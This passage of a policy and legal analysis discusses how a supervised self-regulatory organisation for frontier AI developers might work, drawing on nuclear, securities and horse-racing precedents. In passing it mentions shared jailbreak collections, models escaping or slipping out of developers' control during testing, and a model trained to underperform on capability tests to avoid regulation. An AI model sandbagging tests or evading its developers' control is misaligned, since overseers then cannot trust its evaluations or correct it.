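| Poor performers suffer for it | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, pressure from their boards | Hardly | Fines and bans, but many offenders return | No penalty from an industry body |
| A government agency can step in | Yes, and it can close a plant | Yes, for illegal pollution but not for ignoring the codes | Yes | Yes, but without published rules |

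The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. INPO has 22 members, few enough for every chief executive to know who is letting the others down. Thomas estimates that an AI body would probably have about a dozen. It could inspect all of them every year, which FINRA cannot do with 3,200 firms. But each member would have far more influence than a typical stockbroker, and the body could not easily suspend one that provided a large share of its income.

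AI developers also have some reason to fear each other's mistakes. If officials lose confidence in one developer's safeguards, as they apparently did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, they may well become stricter with the rest. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, argues that credible self-regulation can therefore be in frontier developers' economic interest. But as the earlier example of five firms shows, a policy can benefit all the firms if they all adopt it and still not be worthwhile for one firm to adopt alone.

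Competition makes self-regulation harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. A nuclear operator that closed its plant for repairs in 1979 did not lose customers to the utility in the next state, but an AI developer that delays a model for testing can lose customers within weeks. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. Safer models may sometimes sell better, since businesses do not want an agent that deletes their files, but most customers would not pay for tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

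A rule that binds every American developer would stop them from undercutting each other, but it wouldn't stop foreign rivals from undercutting them. In the earlier example, each of the five firms gained 10 in reduced risk if all of them paid 3 for the safety programme. If the programme also caused each firm to lose 8 in sales to a foreign company outside the agreement, it would cost each firm 11 in total, and the firms would be better off without it. The public might still be better off with the programme, because the gain of 10 leaves out most of the harm an accident would do to other people.

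After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended self-regulation across borders by creating the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which reviews plants around the world. The American industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include two Chinese state-owned companies. But these companies do not compete with American utilities for customers, and American export controls have recently limited what INPO can share abroad, according to INPO's chapter. An equivalent agreement between American and Chinese AI developers would be much harder, since both governments treat the technology as a strategic asset.

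Borrowing inspectors from competing firms would put AI developers' trade secrets at risk. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) expected to borrow about 650 people from the nuclear industry for short assignments in 2025. Under a similar arrangement, a Google researcher who spent a week inspecting OpenAI could learn training methods worth billions of dollars, and would find it hard to disregard them after returning to Google. Permanent inspectors who had to wait before joining a developer would protect secrets better, but they would gradually lose touch with the newest techniques. INPO can also compare unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses across plants, whereas AI evaluators have no equally reliable figures for how close a model came to causing a disaster.

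Insurance is unlikely to put effective pressure on AI developers soon. Even nuclear insurers, with decades of records, offer policies of only $500 million, according to Thomas. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could cost far more. Cyber insurers failed for decades to improve their customers' security, then had some success with basic measures such as prompt software updates. The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents, but no law does the same for AI developers. A similar law would give each developer a financial reason to demand better security from the others, even if no insurer could price the risk accurately.

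### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry already has a body that could take on some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. In April 2026, Thomas noted that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American developer outside it.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards). The members have also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could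 serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing resembles the way the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spreads warnings between plants, and it is useful for the same reason. A jailbreak discovered at one company will often work on another's model, so members can protect themselves by reading the warnings. But the Forum has published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members share or how quickly they act on the warnings. Unlike nuclear operators, members don't have to disclose embarrassing failures.

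The Forum's members have found it easier to cooperate against outsiders than to check each other. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese companies that copy their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers. This may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it also protects the three companies' profits, so they would have a reason to do it even if they didn't care about safety.

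The Forum does not inspect, score or punish its members, and no government agency supervises it. It resembles Responsible Care before certification more than INPO, although it promises the public less and so does less to conceal poor conduct. Its members could go further without waiting for Congress if they complied with competition law. They could report serious incidents to the Forum within days, let its permanent staff inspect their security and safety tests, and have the results read out to all their chief executives together. INPO's founders agreed to much the same within a few years of Three Mile Island. They knew that the NRC could close their plants, and AI developers may not agree to such measures until a public agency has comparable power over them.

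## Designing a supervised self-regulatory body for frontier AI firms

American nuclear operators inspected each other, and a federal agency could close their plants. In 2026 several people proposed giving AI developers a similar arrangement by law, most of them using FINRA as the model. Every frontier developer would have to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and a government supervisor could reject the SRO's rules or act against a developer directly.

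### The proposals of 2026

In April, Thomas proposed that Congress create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organisation. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and members' fees would pay for the Forum's work. If a model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help make biological weapons, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The Forum could fine a developer that skipped them and suspend the model.

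Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adapted the idea in June. Its "frontier AI regulatory organization" would first oversee annual audits of whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, with common standards to follow.

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which asked developers to submit new models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. The AI researcher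 Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making testing compulsory.

Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. It was meant to appeal to banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised government orders. Both industries would help set the standards. At the end of July, Thomas published a more detailed design that changed several parts of the April one.

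| Proposal | Who joins | Supervisor | Board | Who pays | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Large developers, by law | A new agency | One seat per firm, plus independent directors | Developers | The SRO can suspend a model; the agency has the final say |
| Google, June | Developers of frontier models | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Industry and independent directors | Industry | Developers attest that they followed their own frameworks; common tests come later |
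| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks | Federal, but no agency named | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Voluntary review, later a compulsory test |
| Bessent plan, July | Not public | SEC | Not public | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas, July | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, by law | A Commerce Department agency built from CAISI | Elected industry governors and an independent majority | Customers of computing providers, through a levy | Compulsory tests; the supervisor handles suspensions |

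According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model from its first day.

### Protection from lawsuits as the reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue the developer that made it.

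Despite this protection, victims could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of the model, for example when a model escaped during testing. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. Ball intends this threat to keep developers from choosing the most lenient body.

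Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay for frauds that people commit by phone. Competition between the private bodies should also keep costs down and let them try different methods of oversight. These are advantages over a single SRO, whose mistakes could affect the whole industry.

But the scheme works only if developers would rather accept audits than risk lawsuits. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. A developer that expects misuse suits to cost $50 million will join, but one that expects them to cost $10 million will not. The threat of a lawsuit is also weakest for the worst disasters. Ball suggests the protection could stop above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. That would be fairer to victims but would give developers less reason to join.

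Ball would allow a body with only a few members, but Thomas adds that the threat of losing protection from lawsuits together creates little peer pressure in a body that small. If the body is large, the commission may hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one developer's failure. Ball's scheme could be a cheap way to improve protection against everyday fraud and hacking. But a government worried about catastrophe needs to include the developers that would refuse to join, so it has to make membership compulsory.

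### Who has to join

Thomas and Google would both start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations and later replace it with a test of abilities. Google's test would measure whether a model can seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would rely on benchmarks from the start.

Such a test tracks the danger better than a count of operations does, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether a developer must join, and a developer that doesn't want to join could train its model to perform poorly. The law could avoid this problem by using computation or spending to decide which developers must submit models for testing, and the test results to decide which rules apply to each model.

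Hassabis would let the standards body set the benchmarks, while Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold. Thomas is right, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Hassabis also expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. That might encourage developers to join, but it is odd for a safety regulator to honor developers for building a potentially dangerous model.

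### Choosing the supervisor

The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organization, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has the technical knowledge but is not a regulator. Thomas first wanted a new agency, partly to leave CAISI's existing work alone. By July Thomas had decided that a new independent agency could take years to set up, and proposed splitting CAISI instead. CAISI's testing and coordination work would become the core of the supervisor, and its standards work would stay where it is.

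CAISI is currently too unstable to be a dependable institution to build on. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Political control is a risk at any agency, since the president can now dismiss the heads of even independent ones. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence and would choose the supervisor for its expertise.

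That seems sensible, provided the supervisor keeps enough experts of its own. An agency that cannot repeat an SRO's tests will tend to approve whatever the SRO sends it. The levy that pays for the SRO could also pay for the supervisor's testers, so that they do not depend on yearly funding decisions by Congress.

### Seats on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If two public governors side with the industry, the industry wins by 12 votes to 10. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July) that public members' interests can change over time, so that even a board with a public majority drifts away from the public's priorities. An AI board would be especially vulnerable because so many people who understand frontier models have ties to a developer.

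Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt only its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

The weak point in Thomas's design is how it selects independent governors. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. With ten industry governors, five could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, which is a fair aim, but companies should not choose who judges them. Instead, the industry could comment on candidates and the independent governors could choose among them, subject to the supervisor's veto.

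Hassabis would reserve board seats for leading technical experts and the open-source community. Thomas would prefer people with judgement and experience of challenging powerful companies, because the staff can supply the technical knowledge. A board needs some members who can tell when the staff are wrong, but a famous scientist who avoids conflict would be a poor check on an AI company. Nguyen and colleagues would also give seats to allied governments and public interest groups, so that foreigners and bystanders have some say.

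### Writing the rules

Developers know the technology best, so their experts could draft rules faster than a government agency could. Thomas would have the SRO's technical staff write the rules, with help from employees on loan from the companies. The board would vote on each rule, and the supervisor would have to approve it. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could update a test the same way, without waiting months for approval.

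Speed is useful only if the SRO wants to write rules. Once it has met its legal minimum, its members have little reason to ask for more. The agency that supervises the electricity industry's SRO can order it to propose a standard, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers. It could set a topic and a deadline, then write the rule itself if the SRO failed to produce a good one. This is probably the most important part of the design, because developers will be more willing to draft a serious rule if the supervisor will otherwise write it for them.

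Nguyen and colleagues want only neutral, non-industry money to fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". They would let industry money pay for shared testing equipment, but public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. But philanthropists can lose interest and Congress can cut a budget, whereas companies cannot withhold a compulsory levy. A levy therefore answers much of the objection to industry funding, though not the concern about who takes part in setting the standards.

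### Examining the developers

Google's plan is the least strict. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own framework, using a predefined set of documents such as model cards (the developer's published descriptions of its models). The developer could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the SRO confidentially.

A developer with a weak framework could pass this audit easily, much as a chemical company could meet the early Responsible Care codes without polluting less. Auditors who see only prepared documents will also struggle to find what the developer left out. Letting a developer fix faults quickly is good, but the report should still record them, or the SRO won't know which developers keep making the same mistake. Google presents these audits as a first step until common standards exist, and in that role they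 are better than no audits.

Thomas would have the SRO's enforcement staff, separate from the staff who design the tests, examine how a developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. Hassabis concentrates on testing models before release. His standards body would begin with tests designed in consultation with the developers, then create secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

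A 30-day review cannot cover every change to a model. Ball notes that developers now update their models almost weekly, so the rules would have to define which changes are large enough to need a new review. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than one version of a model at one moment. They also want the body to state that its early results are only provisional. Because current tests are so unreliable, that is wiser than issuing a certificate that the public could mistake for a guarantee.

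The SRO would also become a target for spies, since its examiners would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. If officials wait until the first alarming result to decide, they may classify far more than they need to.

### Fines, suspensions and appeals

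Thomas's April proposal let the SRO suspend a model, fine its developer and, in an extreme case, bar the developer from operating. The July version leaves suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor. The SRO could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, and most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

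The change brings Thomas closer to the Cato Institute, which would keep sanctions in government hands or delay them until an agency had reviewed them. The reason for this is practical as well as constitutional, since competitors on the SRO's board might gain if it suspended a popular model by mistake.

Waiting for a hearing would be dangerous if examiners discovered on a Friday that a model due out on Monday could plan a devastating cyberattack. The law could let the SRO's staff stop a release for a few days, without a vote by the industry governors, while the supervisor decides whether to extend the order. For a model already in use, the SRO could restrict the dangerous function first and leave the rest of the service running.

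Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each would want its rivals examined. But members may also review each other leniently to avoid retaliation, as audit firms did. The supervisor therefore needs the power to punish a developer directly and to sanction an SRO that neglects its duty.

### What it would cost

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest developers each spend roughly $10 billion or more a year on AI research and development. It lists seven such American companies, so their total would be at least $70 billion. The 200 engineers would cost less than 0.3 per cent of that.

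The $70 billion is a rough figure and includes more than computing. If computing makes up half of it, the experts would cost about 0.6 per cent of the companies' computing bill. The SRO would also need lawyers, secure offices and computing power for its own tests. If these tripled its budget to $600 million, the total would still be only about 1.7 per cent of the computing bill. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, more than twice that amount.

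Finding 200 suitable people would be harder than paying them. Many would have to come from the developers, which could leave the companies' safety teams short-staffed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scholarships in exchange for service, stable careers and strict rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a way to get hired by a developer.

In April, Thomas wanted developers to pay fees. The SRO would have only about a dozen members, so a developer that paid a fifth of the budget could pressure it by threatening to fight every increase. In July, Thomas switched to a levy on companies that provide computing power, and these companies would pass the levy on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. This spreads the cost and makes the SRO less dependent on any one developer. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power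 and also develop AI. The levy would have to cover the computing power they use themselves, or they would gain an advantage over developers that rent it.

Nguyen and colleagues want each developer to commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. Under a compulsory scheme, the law could guarantee both.

### Foreign and open-weight models

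American rules would achieve less if customers could switch to a foreign model. The Bessent plan surfaced just as the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. Hassabis would apply the same tests to all frontier models, regardless of where they come from or whether people can download them.

Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them votes or board seats. American cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified the version used in the United States. This restriction should work reasonably well for business customers, who mostly buy from large, visible suppliers, but a determined individual could still access the model abroad.

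Open-weight models are harder to control, because the developer may have no American business to punish and anyone can keep a copy. Thomas proposes a public register of approved models, which the supervisor would test at public expense. A company that wanted to run an open-weight model would have to choose one from the register and attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. The register could keep a careless hospital or bank from using an unsafe model, but it would do little to stop a terrorist who had downloaded one.

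Google hopes other countries will accept American approvals and offer their own in return. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would trust a body funded by American companies, which is another reason they propose giving allies seats. Kahn points out that even widely accepted approvals would not cover a model that a government built for its own army.

### The case against a role for the companies

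Several critics think better design cannot solve the basic problem. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also asked it to require independent audits and leave states free to pass stricter laws. The signatories, who ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, argued that developers had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

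Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a similar lesson from finance, where an SRO can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* reports an objection from within the industry by Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who does not think a small group of AI companies should define the rules for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to decide which problems count as harm. An SRO that deals only with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would leave other laws to cover fraud, privacy and jobs.

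Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would move some of that influence into a public process. Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same money, speed and expertise. Thomas doubts it ever would, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. This is the best argument for an SRO, but it depends on what Congress is willing to do, and voters' alarm about AI may be changing that.

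The coalition's main demand also conflicts less with Thomas's July design than it first appears. The government can set the standards whenever it chooses if the supervisor can order a rule, reject a weak draft and write its own, but the companies largely set them if the supervisor can only approve or refuse what the industry submits.

Cato worries that the supervisor would gradually take over the SRO and make it as slow as a government agency. It recommends several smaller bodies, such as one for cyberattacks under the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing. Specialized bodies would probably write better tests. But a single model can pose all of these risks, so its developer might need approval from several bodies, and no existing department is responsible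 for loss of control. Specialist teams within one SRO would keep most of the benefit with less confusion.

### What exists in December 2026

The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but it has no legal force. It provides for no penalties or supervising agency and does not require companies to publish their audits, according to National Law Review. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did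 not sign.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report around then. It has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump gave it no stated role in enforcing the accord when he created it. But one of its leaders, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. The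 arrangement he suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* would supply part of what the accord lacks. Auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The White House told them to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved, and the partnership stalled. They then decided to go ahead alone, hoping to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

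The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and define how developers' voluntary commitments should work. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA's planners disagreed about whether it should also test models, since some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly. The planners had considered former officials from the Trump and Biden administrations for chief executive. A well-connected chief executive might help SAFA win government backing later, but could not force developers to comply.

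Anthropic has also acted alone. On 12 September Amodei published a three-part plan for slowing the industry down and committed the company to the first part, which gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The main argument for a body that can bind every developer is that one developer's restraint gains little time if its competitors keep going.

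Two bills would create legal duties. One is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that covers risk management, company governance and independent evaluation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

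Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This requirement protects developers from arbitrary orders like those of June, but the standard is high, and experts may struggle to prove such a danger in advance.

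| | Parts of a supervised SRO it has | Parts it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Shared promises, outside auditors, meetings to set standards | Compulsory membership, a supervisor, penalties |
| SAFA, as planned | An industry body that writes standards and sets auditors' qualifications | Compulsory membership, a supervisor, legal force |
| Anthropic's own measures | Deep access for outside evaluators | Any hold over other developers |
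| FRONTIER Act | Legal duties and independent evaluation | An industry rule-making body, as far as has been reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Legal duties, registered evaluators, a government agency that receives their reports | An industry rule-making body; a way to stop a model without going to court |

### Prospects in the new Congress

In April Thomas called an SRO the most politically viable path to regulation. Companies would get uniform national rules and a role in writing them, and safety advocates would get enforceable rules. That argument looks less convincing now, because the Trump administration did not take up the partnership the companies wanted and the advocates' September letter rejected standards set by companies.

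Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans are interested in regulation, and one co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. But Democrats are divided over whether to create new committees for AI, since some incoming chairs want to keep their authority over it.

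State law is the hardest issue. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules, while Trahan's new version would override only those less strict than the federal ones. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no agreement on this in early December. The leading proposals it lists include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but not an SRO.

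Congress is therefore more likely to pass a law on audits and reporting than to create an AI version of FINRA in one step. Such a law could let the supervisor recognise an industry body as an SRO later, as the Maloney Act of 1938 let the SEC register associations of securities dealers. SAFA could apply if it accepted an independent majority on its board, opened membership to every frontier developer and let the supervisor rewrite its rules. Until a body was recognised, the supervisor would enforce the legal duties itself, so developers could not escape them by failing to agree on one.

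## Legal limits on private licensing and rule-making

If SAFA became a recognised SRO and stopped a model worth billions of dollars, the developer would probably sue. It could argue that a private body may not exercise government power, that its rivals had conspired against it, or that the order violated its right to free speech. Litigants have already tried such arguments against the regulators of stockbrokers, dentists and horse racing. An SRO can be designed to withstand most of these challenges, but usually only by making it somewhat slower or less independent.

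### Why a private regulator needs an agency above it

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, neither may hand that power to a private body that no public official controls. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages for their competitors. Congress then let producers propose coal prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld that arrangement in 1940. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same test and allowed a private company to calculate telephone companies' contributions to a public fund, because the figures had no effect until the Federal Communications Commission accepted them.

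Horse racing has produced the most useful recent rulings because Congress copied the securities model there. A 2020 law lets a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the authority's judgement. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to rewrite the authority's rules, and the courts that have ruled since have accepted this part of the law.

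Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, can enforce federal law. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025) upheld the authority's enforcement powers because the FTC can review any penalty afresh and can write rules restricting investigations. The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) struck those powers down because the authority can investigate, search and fine people before the FTC becomes involved. The court compared this to a city letting private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later, and said everyone would agree that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

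The disagreement arose partly because the challengers attacked the whole law, so the Sixth Circuit needed to find only some lawful uses of it. One such use is a penalty for whipping a horse too often, which officials can check by watching a video of the race. AI cases would rarely be so simple, since investigators might have to search a developer's logs to learn whether it had hidden a test result. The court also left open whether the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to the authority's investigators. An AI statute should therefore specify what an SRO's examiners may see and when they need an official's permission.

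In August 2026 the US government asked the Supreme Court to settle the enforcement question. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) pointed out that since December 2025 the authority has needed the FTC's approval to issue a subpoena or bring a lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit thinks such a rule cannot save the law, because an agency may not rewrite Congress's division of powers. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

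| | FINRA | Electricity reliability body (NERC) | Horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency rewrite its rules? | Yes | No, but it can reject them or order a new proposal | Yes, since 2022 |
| Can the agency enforce the rules itself? | Yes | Yes | No, according to the Fifth Circuit |
| Do penalties wait for the agency? | Usually during an appeal, but not bars or expulsions | For at least 30 days | Only if the agency or its judge orders it |
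| How have courts treated it? | Repeatedly upheld, with a recent limit on expulsions | No appeals court has struck it down | Rules upheld; courts split on enforcement |

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, which had tried to expel a brokerage through a fast procedure, probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the case. An expelled brokerage would have to close, so winning later would not help it. An AI developer barred from releasing its main model could make a similar argument.

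An AI statute would be safest from legal challenge if the supervisor could edit the SRO's rules, enforce them directly and withdraw the SRO's recognition. The supervisor should also approve subpoenas, fines and suspensions before they take effect. The SRO's staff then could not stop a release on their own authority, even for a few days. They could instead call an on-duty official at the supervisor, who would decide within hours whether to sign the order. This would add little delay if the official understood the evidence, but the supervisor would need experts available every night and weekend.

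Routine test updates could be faster. The supervisor could approve a rule on what a biological weapons test must measure and how the SRO may replace old questions. The SRO could then change questions under that rule without new approval, but it would need the supervisor's approval to change the passing score.

### Whether the directors are federal officers

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, with Senate approval for the most senior. If the governors of a self-regulatory organization were federal officers, AI developers could not elect them.

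The Fifth Circuit held that the horseracing authority's directors are not officers because the authority is private. The court applied a test from a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if a special law creates it for government purposes and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the horseracing law, and the government does not choose its directors.

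Critics think this makes the Constitution too easy to avoid. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because people who enforce federal law must be properly appointed. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* similarly argues that the directors' powers matter more than the corporation's legal form. A Texas racing company has asked the Supreme Court to take up this question. The tracking site Supreme Court Report has estimated a 28 per cent chance that it will, about seven times the usual rate.

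For now, developers should incorporate the SRO themselves, and the supervisor should be able to veto governors but not appoint them. Thomas's design largely does this, although Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. Having a selection committee choose them would be safer. The law should also require the supervisor's head to appoint the governors if a court decides that they are officers. The SRO could then keep working, but with much less independence.

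### A supervisor the president can dismiss

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. It overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases or sues people, so the president must be able to control its leaders. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, citing the central bank's distinct history. An AI supervisor has no such history, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will.

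A president could therefore dismiss officials who blocked a model the White House wanted, or who approved one from a company it disliked. Thomas relies on the independence of the SRO's private board, which depends on the outcome of the dispute about appointments. If the courts decide that board members are federal officers with executive power, the president may be able to dismiss them too.

Congress can still control how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one opposition vote. But a president who wanted no regulation could keep the commission from acting by leaving seats empty. Congress could require four votes to weaken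 a safety rule and let a single official issue a temporary emergency order. It could also require published reasons for every decision and let courts review them. These steps would make political interference slower and more visible, but could not prevent it.

### The dental board and its rivals

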